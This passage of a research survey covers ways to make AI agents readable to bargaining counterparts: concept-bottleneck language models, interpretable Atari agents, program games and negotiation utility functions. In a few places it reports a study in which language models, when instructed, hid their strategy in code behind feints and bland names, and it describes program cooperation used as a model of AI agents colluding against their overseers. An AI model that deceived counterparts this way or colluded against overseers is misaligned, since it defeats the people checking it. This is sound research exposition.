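Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a side channel to Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The side channel is a layer of unlabelled neurons next to the concept layer, and both feed the output. The model could learn to rely on the unlabelled neurons instead of the concepts. To prevent this, the team trained a classifier to detect the concepts from the side channel while training the side channel to make the classifier fail.

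They tested the result by setting one concept high and the others to zero, letting the model write without a prompt, and checking whether the text belonged to the chosen category. With four categories of news as concepts, the text matched 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the adversarial training. With DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, it matched 76% of the time, compared with 21%. A concept layer placed beside an unrestricted channel can therefore have little influence, even though it detects the concepts accurately.

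These generators used their datasets' labels as concepts, so they had very few. A news generator whose only concepts are world, sport, business and technology leaves almost everything about a sentence to the side channel. The survey by Gao and colleagues lists this model as a hybrid design.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

The largest attempt to fix the shortage of concepts is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it from scratch at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words and can write several at once.

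To build the concept library, the team had a language model attach short descriptive tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. The team grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Of the 33,732 final labels, about 33,600 concern content. The others cover tone, references to demographic groups, and eight categories relevant to alignment. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

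To check that the names made sense to people, the team showed human raters the words most characteristic of a concept and asked how well different names fitted those words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names taken from neighbouring concepts scored below 3. This is reassuring about the naming, although the comparison covered only 34 concepts.

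A fixed library is especially appealing in bargaining. Two networks trained in the same way can perform equally well using different internal mechanisms, so a counterpart that had learned to read one sparse agent might have to start again with the next. Madsen and colleagues argue that their library gives every model trained with it the same interface. If several owners built agents on one library, a counterpart could compare them concept by concept. The list of concepts is too long for a person to read through, but another AI system could search it.

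### Known, unknown and residual

In an ordinary language model, the main network produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final layer turns it into a score for every possible next token. These scores are called logits. Steerling inserts a concept module between the two, which splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

Each concept in the library has its own learned pattern of numbers. The known part is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its concept's current strength. The unknown part is calculated the same way, using about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model forms on its own. The residual is whatever is left after the first two parts.

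Because the final layer is linear, the logit of any token is the sum of the contributions from the three parts:

logit = known contribution + unknown contribution + residual contribution

The known contribution is itself a sum of one term per concept, as in the three-concept example. A reader can see, for instance, that a particular concept added 0.8 to the logit of the word "refuse".

This decomposition is exact because the residual is defined as the hidden state minus the other two parts. The three parts would still add up to the hidden state if the concepts were random noise and the residual carried all the useful information. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition exact but uninformative in practice. To discourage this, they randomly drop the residual during training and train the unknown part to reproduce whatever the known part misses.

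*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account from the same company, described a module with no residual, in which every prediction passed through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared versions of Steerling with and without the residual, and kept it because removing it reduced capability too much.

### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

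Madsen and colleagues use four metrics to test whether the module works as intended.

| Metric | What it measures | Better | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting which library concepts a new passage contains | Lower | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Statistical overlap between the known and unknown parts | Lower | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the logit, in absolute size, that comes from known and unknown concepts together | Higher | 0.876 |
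| Known concept alignment | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match its name | Higher | 3.77 |

The concept loss is less impressive than it looks, because it averages over the whole library and almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In the team's test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If that rate is typical, giving every concept the same tiny probability in every passage would produce a loss of about 0.0023.

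Concept contribution matters most to a counterpart, but it's easy to misread because it counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. A value of 0.876 therefore doesn't mean that nearly 88% of each prediction is readable. Suppose the known part contributes 6 to a logit, the unknown part 1 and the residual 1. The metric is then (6 + 1) / 8 = 0.875. If the known part contributes 1 and the unknown part 6, the metric is the same, but a reader with the library could name only an eighth of the total. With a value of 0.876, the share that passes through named concepts could be anywhere from nearly nothing to 0.876.

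The metrics also don't show whether the rest of the network responds to the concepts. On a checkpoint from late in the first stage of training, the team tried to steer the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's pattern to the hidden states of earlier layers. A language model scored the outputs on a scale from 0 to 2. The target concept was somewhat more evident with steering than when the team asked for it in the prompt (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. For about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, no strength of intervention made the concept active. The team attributed these results to the lack of such interventions in training, and added a training phase with steering to correct the problem.

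The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters. The other 96% form an ordinary dense network that decides how active each concept should be, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand that part. If an agent built this way refused an offer, it could do most of the weighing before the concept module, which would then show only the concepts used to word the refusal.

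### What the bottleneck costs as models grow

OpenAI's sparse networks stopped being readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, so a concept model with 8 billion parameters is a large step up in scale, even if it is readable in a narrower sense. To find out whether the bottleneck hurts performance more as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models over three orders of magnitude of compute. One family predicted the next token in the usual way, another used diffusion, and the other two added the concept module to these designs. At each of four compute budgets, the team trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

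Ten times as much compute cut the loss of the ordinary next-token models by about 13% and that of their concept versions by about 15%, so the penalty from the bottleneck did not grow with scale. Madsen and colleagues don't treat the faster fall as an advantage, because the library is the same size in every model. The concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, so the smallest concept models start with a handicap that shrinks as models grow. They conclude that the bottleneck imposes a small, fixed penalty. The data support this for the range they tested, and the trend from the small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well (2.61 predicted, 2.72 measured).

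They also report that all four interpretability metrics improved with compute, and conclude that larger models become easier to understand, but the evidence for this is thinner. Compute alone explained between half and three quarters of the variation in the metrics. Steerling's independence loss was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by one way of extending the trend but worse than the 0.62 predicted by another. This loss stayed low for most of Steerling's training, then rose sharply in the final third as the known and unknown parts came to carry overlapping information. In 2025, Ismail and colleagues had used different measures of concept detection and of how much each concept focuses on particular words, and found that both stayed flat as models grew. Both studies found that this kind of legibility doesn't get worse with size.

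Madsen and colleagues compared the full-size Steerling with open models of similar size from other developers, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of theirs. Those models also differ from Steerling in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the bottleneck's effect on performance, but it does make a very large loss unlikely. All these results come from a company with a commercial interest in showing that legibility sacrifices little performance. A counterpart would have good reason to want someone else to repeat the measurements, especially that of the share that passes through known concepts alone.

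### An agent that watched the wrong paddle

Language models of this kind predict text. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) put bottlenecks into agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. They trained these successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, on nine Atari video games.

A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. During training, a small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. The designers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and the finished agent uses this tree to act. In a skiing game, for example, one agent steered right because its horizontal distance from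 the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

The clearest result came from Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The tree of one high-scoring agent mostly compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then noticed that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle is a more reliable guide to the ball's height than the ball itself.

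To confirm this, the team made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of opaque agents trained on the same game, which had evidently learned the same shortcut. A common post hoc method, which highlights the parts of the image that influence a decision, had not revealed the shortcut. For the opaque agents, it had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play. Once the tree had exposed the problem, the team easily fixed it by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

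Like the circuit for nesting depth, the tree let its readers predict a failure that ordinary play had not revealed. An agent that decides whether to fight could have a similar flaw. It might appear to respond to the size of an offer while responding to something that usually accompanies a good offer.

### How the readable players scored

The SCoBots did at least as well as opaque agents on all nine games and slightly better on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. However, they had two advantages. They got their list of objects from a tool that reads the game's memory almost perfectly, whereas the opaque agents had to learn from pixels. The researchers also helped them by removing concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, adding rewards. In the skiing game, SCoBots with this help reached human-level scores, while both the opaque agents and the SCoBots without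 it did worse than random play.

Imperfect vision seems to be a smaller problem. When the team made the object detector miss 5% of objects and blurred the positions by a few pixels, only the results in Kangaroo got noticeably worse, though the agents in this test used the neural network instead of the tree. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) then introduced a version for Atari games that learns to detect objects without labels and chooses its actions by a set of rules.

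Bargaining involves other agents, and concept bottlenecks have already been used in settings with several agents. Delfosse and colleagues cite two earlier projects, one by Grupen and colleagues and one by Zabounidis and colleagues. In both, the agents became more interpretable while remaining competitive. The second project allows an optional residual layer that passes extra information to the part that chooses the action. SCoBots omit such a layer to keep the agent understandable.

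### Concepts for goals, costs and terms

The Pong tree revealed which cue the agent followed but not what it was trying to achieve, since an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle both play for points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents tend to learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points. A reader of the tree could see that the agent stays down and punches. To learn that it would climb if climbing earned more points, the reader would need to know the reward, which is part of the game and not one of the agent's concepts. The agent did complete the level after the team added a reward for approaching the young kangaroo.

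The concepts in these games are positions, distances, speeds and colours. Steerling's library is far broader, but its concepts describe what text is about. The team's classification puts 38% of them under science, with technology and the social sciences at 15% each. Even the eight alignment categories describe subject matter, since the annotating model assigned them to passages by relevance. If the library has a concept for contract negotiation, it should become active whenever the model reads or writes about contracts, whether or not getting the contract is one of the agent's goals. The neuron for Jack's hunger in the previous section had the same problem, which naming the neuron in advance wouldn't have solved.

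Two examples from Sun and colleagues come closer. "Overpriced" is a judgement about acceptable terms, and its weight in the predictor shows how much price counts against a restaurant. However, the judgement is the reviewer's, and the model only learned to recognise it. The second example is a chatbot with four concept neurons, two that detect whether a request is benign or harmful and two that make the reply benign or toxic. The last two describe the model's own behaviour, and setting them produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. But a counterpart could not learn from this control which kind of reply the chatbot gives when nobody sets those neurons.

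The architecture allows a concept for the agent's own costs. The three-concept agent above needed only concepts for the terms of the deal and a linear rule for combining them, and a SCoBot with the offered share among its inputs could expose a minimum acceptable share as plainly as it exposed the 15 pixels. But labels for these concepts are hard to obtain. Anyone can check whether a passage is about contract law, and an emulator can supply the ball's position, but labeling how much an agent would lose from a failed deal requires someone who already knows the amount. The owner may know it, but the concept layer would then learn whatever figure the owner chose to write down.

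## The case for agents written as programs

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In most modern agents a neural network holds the policy, but a designer can also write it as source code. A counterpart could then read the policy, run it on situations of its own choosing, and sometimes prove that it has a certain property. The three-concept agent from the previous section needs only two lines of Python:

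```
minimum = 0.4 + 0.2 * late + 0.3 * broken
decision = "accept" if share > minimum else "refuse"
```

The first line gives the worst terms the agent will accept. If a counterpart runs the code with a share of 0.5 and late payment, the agent refuses, because the minimum is then 0.6. The counterpart can also prove that the agent accepts a share above 0.9 in every case, because `late` and `broken` are always 0 or 1 and the minimum therefore never exceeds 0.9. Tests of an opaque agent could make such a claim likely but couldn't prove it.

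All of this assumes that the code on display is the code that runs, which the counterpart has to establish separately.

### Three ways to obtain a program

Few people could write a good policy for a difficult task by hand. One alternative is to train a neural network and then distil it into a decision tree, as Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did in 2018 with a method called VIPER. The tree attempts the task, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reaches. VIPER then trains a new tree on all the examples so far, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would do more harm, and repeats the process. VIPER uses the situations the tree reaches because the tree makes mistakes that the network wouldn't, and needs examples of how to recover from them.

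The trees performed as well as the networks on three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, a simplified version of Pong, and Atari Pong with the positions of the objects supplied as numbers. A tree is a finite list of paths with simple numerical conditions, so a solver can check all of them. The researchers proved that the pole-balancing tree keeps the pole stable, that the simplified Pong tree never loses, and that the Atari Pong tree is robust to small changes in its input. To prove that an agent never loses, they needed a mathematical model of the game as well as of the agent. A similar model of a negotiation would be hard to write.

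Another approach, programmatic reinforcement learning, searches for a policy within a small programming language. Verma, Murali and colleagues introduced a version in 2018 that also starts from a trained network. The designer specifies which operations a program may use, and the search looks for programs that act much like the network. In simulated car racing, the programs drove slower laps than the network but finished some unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed. The team could also prove bounds on the programs' steering.

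A language model can also write the code directly, without imitating a trained network or using a special language. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied language models writing programs that play against each other. They did not formally verify the programs or compare them with neural policies.

### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs:

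| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In the ordinary game, A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both defect and each gets 1.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which the players cooperate even though the game is played only once.

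This solution is fragile. If one player renames a variable or adds a blank line, the texts differ and both programs defect. Two owners who independently had the same idea would almost certainly get 1 each. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried a looser version, in which language models wrote programs that judged how similar the opponent's code was to their own. In 10 matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, although the models had not coordinated beforehand. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had instructed both models to write this kind of program.

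### Cooperation by simulation

A program could simulate its opponent and copy its move, rather than compare their source code. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld published a fix in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies that program's move.

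When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2 instead of 3. With the payoffs above, no other program does better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/3.

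The repair works however the programs are worded, because only their behaviour matters. This also makes it a weak argument for source code. The opponent's program can be run without being readable, so an opaque network would work just as well if its owner were willing to share it.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can also look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies simple agents that decide by doing this. One of them, DupocBot, searches all proofs up to a maximum length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

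When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which looks circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself.

Suppose two copies of DupocBot play each other. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this conditional from the source code, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that both copies cooperate. With a large enough limit on proof length, each copy finds such a proof, and both players get 3. DupocBot also cooperates with programs whose code is very different from its own, provided it can prove that they cooperate.

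### Checking the proofs by machine

Such arguments are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Their formalisation, described in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, is about 159,000 lines long. AI agents wrote most of it, but readers don't have to trust them because Lean checks the result. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), an earlier paper from the group, covered nine programs, and an AI pipeline reproduced 40 of its 45 theorems about their pairings without human help.

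The project also settled an open problem about DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any valid proof about them into another valid proof of the same length. The swap therefore reverses both players' actions. Since it also makes the two programs trade places, they must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 5 and CupodBot 0.

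This example should worry an owner who wants a readable agent. CupodBot's code is completely open, and it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It still loses to DupocBot, which is not an aggressive program, because no proof that DupocBot will defect exists within CupodBot's proof limit.

The proof search is finite but far too long to carry out, so Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do instead of running them. Some outcomes remain unknown because one program's decision may depend on whether another's search fails, and a proof of that failure may be longer than any proof in the search. In the group's main set of eight programs, the outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

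### When a program sees only part of its opponent

A counterpart will rarely see everything about an agent. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The program cooperates if it assigns at least a set probability, which they call caution, to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. They measure transparency from 0, where the program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces.

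Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and a behavioural measure of transparency, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The thresholds come from one game and eight hand-picked programs, so the exact numbers mean little. Duclaux and colleagues use the cooperation as a model of AI agents colluding against their overseers, so they don't regard it as good news.

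They also prove a result that carries over more easily to bargaining. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then fixed choices of program can sustain only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Partial transparency therefore helps only if it reveals the behaviour that matters. If a counterpart tests an agent on a known set of cases, the owner can change what the agent does in all the others, including when the talks fail.

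### Can language models read strategic code?

Besides using proofs, one can read a program by asking a language model what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 Python programs from a public research library, averaging 76 lines, that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

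A model might recognise a famous strategy from its name without following the code. The researchers therefore made a masked version, without comments and with meaningless class names, and an obfuscated version, in which a tool also scrambled the names of functions and variables. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models they tested.

| Model and how it answered | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
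|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, step by step | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B), at once | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect of obfuscation minor. This is fair for the strongest models, which lost only a few points, but Qwen 2.5 Coder fell to the level of a coin toss. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model they tried it on. All the models did worse on the 85 of 239 programs that use random numbers.

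The best of these models still got about one program in eight wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The bigger limitation is that they were asked how a program treats a partner that never gives it trouble, whereas a bargaining counterpart wants to know how the program responds to a low offer or a threat. The obfuscation was also mild, since it changed the names in the code but not its structure. An owner who wanted to mislead a reader could rewrite the logic.

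### The programs that language models wrote

In the second part of the study, the language model Kimi K2 played both sides of a repeated program game. In each of 10 stages, each side wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played each other. Before writing the next program, each side saw the code its opponent had just used. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing.

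The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The researchers gave each agent one of three objectives. Payoff-maximising agents had to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. Deceptive agents had to maximise their score too, but could mislead the opponent, including through how they wrote their code. The deception was therefore a response to instructions and doesn't show that models deceive without them.

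Agents with different objectives wrote recognisably different programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they used feints (code meant mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Payoff-maximisers mixed attack and defence. Another language model, GPT-4o, made these classifications, and it could read each agent's English plan as well as its code. The opponents could not see the plans, so the results don't show that someone with only the code would have spotted the feints.

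All three types of agent scored best against cooperative agents, but deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so openness alone did not eliminate deception.

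The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the language model could adjust its strategy between stages based on how the opponent had played. They grew more complex in the Coin Game but simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, because short programs that reciprocate cooperation are hard to beat there.

One deceptive agent planned to conceal that it was predicting its opponent's moves by using misleading comments, a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and bland names for the functions it actually used. The finished program contained no decoy and no comments, perhaps because the coding instructions forbade comments. It kept the bland names, but it also contained a loop that tried each move, predicted the opponent's reply and scored the result, so anyone who followed the loop could see what the agent was doing.

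A good argument for writing agents as programs is that the code has to contain the computation that produces the behaviour, however misleading its names are. The argument gets weaker as programs grow, because a reader can trace one loop in 60 lines but not thousands of loops that affect one another.

### Using a language model as the interpreter

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They wanted agents to adapt to each other's actual policies instead of guessing them from past behaviour. Feeding one network's weights into another takes a lot of computation, and the weights have no clear meaning to the network that receives them. Lin and colleagues therefore write each policy as code and have a language model read it.

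The language model receives the opponent's program and writes a reply to it. The system runs both programs, returns the score and any errors to the model, and asks for an improved version. The players take turns doing this. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several simple coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a grid world where agents must cooperate to collect food. The agents in these tasks benefit from being understood, so the results provide little evidence about owners with something to hide.

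A strategy can even be written without code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) argues that if a program mainly queries an AI system about what the opponent will do, the program itself contributes very little. In his game, each strategy is a short English document, and a language model determines what the strategy implies when it meets another. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best.

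Glass supports this choice with a 2013 tournament in which entrants submitted programs that could read each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the opponent's code and played at random. A language model handles differences in wording much better than a program that compares texts or searches for proofs, but it can misread a strategy. In Glass's game, an agent gains about five times as much when another agent shares with it as it gives up by sharing, so an agent loses a lot if its cooperative document looks hostile to others.

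### Replacing the program with a number

Trained networks are collections of adjustable numbers, which fit poorly with a theory about proofs and source code. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, extend program games to this setting. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number, θ, and its probability of cooperating is:

probability = σ(own θ + γ × other player's θ)

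The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The constant γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is zero, the game is the ordinary one.

Suppose both numbers start at zero, so each player cooperates half the time, with the payoffs in the table above. A player that raises its own θ slightly becomes more likely to cooperate, and loses 1.5 points per unit of added probability. The other player's probability of cooperating also rises, by γ times as much, and the first player gains 3.5 points per unit of that increase. Raising θ therefore increases the player's expected payoff if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, so γ must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. Above this threshold, two selfish players who adjust their numbers in small steps move towards cooperation.

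When γ is 0.7, the players start moving towards cooperation but can't sustain it, because once both reach the cooperative extreme, either can gain by making a large change to its own number. When γ is 1.5, neither player can gain by leaving that extreme.

Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to the opponent. Networks that began above the threshold learned to cooperate, but networks that began with no response to either number did not reliably do so. If this holds for larger systems, giving agents access to each other's parameters won't be enough to make them cooperate, because ordinary training may never teach them to use that access. The model is also far simpler than a network with billions of weights, because each player has only one number, whose meaning is fixed in advance.

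### What no reader can decide

Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, limits what anyone can learn from source code. It rules out any procedure that can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every agent written as a program, whether the agent would ever accept a share below 0.4. For any program X, we can build an agent that runs X to the end and then accepts a share of 0.1. If X never finishes, the agent never accepts anything. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

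The theorem is a limited obstacle to bargaining because it rules out only a checker that works on every program. It doesn't prevent proofs about a particular program, such as the two-line agent above, and it doesn't apply to restricted languages. A decision tree, for example, has no loops and always reaches an answer, so a solver can examine every path. An owner who wants to be understood can use such a language or supply a proof with the code, and a counterpart can refuse to deal with anything it can't analyse. Owners who don't want to be understood still have an advantage, because they can always write a program that defeats a given checker.

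### How much a readable program can do

The nine Atari games played by Delfosse and colleagues' decision trees are the largest tasks described here on which fully readable policies have matched neural ones. The trees were given a list of the objects on the screen. The language-model programs in the Coin Game are also fully readable, but they played on a three-by-three grid.

None of these tasks involves negotiating in ordinary language, which would almost certainly require a program to call a language model. If the model supplied the value of `broken` in the two-line agent, that value would be as hard to explain as one from the encoder in a concept bottleneck. Code that calls a language model is only as readable as that model, and the most important part of the decision may well happen inside the call.

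A completely readable program may not reveal what its owner wants. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed contain no reference to payoffs. DupocBot's code specifies when it will cooperate, but not how much its owner values cooperation. In the prize example, the owner of an averse responder could submit a program that fights if offered a share below 0.4. A proposer that read the program and knew it would run would offer 0.4, avoiding a fight. The proposer would know exactly which offers the program accepts, but not that its owner expected only 0.1 from a fight.

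## The case for neurosymbolic agents with an explicit objective

The code in the last example contained the agent's rule but not the owner's reasons for it. A designer can instead write down what the agent values and let the agent work out what to do. Neurosymbolic systems, which combine learned networks with explicit rules, logic or planning, make this possible even when the input is messy. In the version best suited to bargaining, networks interpret the input and predict the outcome of each action, a written objective scores each predicted outcome, and a planner picks the action whose outcome scores best. The main argument for this design is that the goal has a known location, so a counterpart that wants to know how the agent weighs delay against money can read one formula instead of searching a network.

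This works only if the agent uses the formula when it acts. Many systems use a written objective only in training, to compute the rewards that shape a network, which then acts without it. Editing the formula in a planning agent could change its next decision, but editing a trained network's reward would have no effect until someone retrained the network.

### Negotiators that carry a utility function

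Research on automated negotiation has long used explicit objectives. Much of it runs on GENIUS, a Java platform on which agents built by different teams negotiate with one another. GENIUS has hosted the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) since 2010, according to de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026). Each negotiation problem has a set of issues and a preference profile for each agent. The profile is typically a utility function that stays private and fixed throughout the talks, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025). The problems also have a reservation value and a discount factor, which lowers a deal's value as time passes. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) lists both for each problem it uses.

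In the classic problems, the utility function is additive. The agent rates the outcome on each issue from 0 to 1, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a supplier gives price a weight of 0.6, payment date 0.3 and contract length 0.1. It rates a price of 100 as 1, 80 as 0.5 and 60 as 0. It rates payment on delivery as 1, payment after 30 days as 0.6 and payment after 90 days as 0. It rates a two-year contract as 1 and a one-year contract as 0. The supplier's reservation value is 0.5.

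| Offer | From price | From payment | From length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, after 90 days, two years | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 80, on delivery, one year | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| **No deal (reservation value)** | | | | **0.50** |
| 80, after 30 days, one year | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 60, on delivery, two years | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The supplier prefers every offer above the marked row to walking away. A buyer that could read the weights would also learn that cutting the price from 100 to 80 lowers the supplier's utility by 0.3, as much as delaying payment from delivery to 90 days. If the buyer badly needs the delay, it can offer the higher price in return. The three-concept agent described earlier had a similar formula, but nobody could tell whether its weights stood for preferences or beliefs. The supplier's weights stand only for preferences, because this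 kind of agent keeps its beliefs about the other side in a separate model.

The strategy that uses the utility function can be simple too. Dave de Jonge's MiCRO strategy neither learns nor models its opponent, yet it outperformed the strongest agents from four ANAC contests. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues take this as a sign that the classic problems are too easy. It also suggests that on such problems an owner loses little by using a strategy that anyone can follow. Other problems are much larger. The tree-search negotiator in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) faced ten issues with ten values each, which gives 10 billion possible agreements. Its utility function was not additive, and its reservation value was 0.

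In these contests, the organisers give each agent its utility function. A real owner would have to work out its own utility function, and people find it hard to put numbers on what they want. After 2018, ANAC began to give agents incomplete knowledge of their utility functions, and the agents in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) had to approximate the user's preferences. The formula in such an agent is an estimate, so the owner may get a deal it dislikes. An inaccurate estimate is less of a problem for the counterpart, because the agent still acts on it.

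### How a fallback changes an offer

Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, give an example in which the reservation value directly alters what an agent proposes. Bo wants to have dinner with Ace and has time for one proposal. If Ace refuses, Bo eats a meal from the freezer. The expected utility of a proposal is:

expected utility = chance of acceptance × utility + chance of refusal × reservation value

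| Proposal | Utility to Bo | Estimated chance that Ace accepts | Expected utility if the freezer meal is worth 0 | Expected utility if it is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | **0.34** |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.27** | 0.29 |

When Bo has no fallback, the best proposal is fast food, the safer option. Sushi is riskier, but it becomes the best proposal once the fallback is worth more than about 0.13, so Bo proposes it when the fallback is worth 0.2. An observer who knew every other number and saw Bo propose sushi could therefore conclude only that the fallback was worth more than about 0.13, while someone reading the agent's settings would see that it was 0.2.

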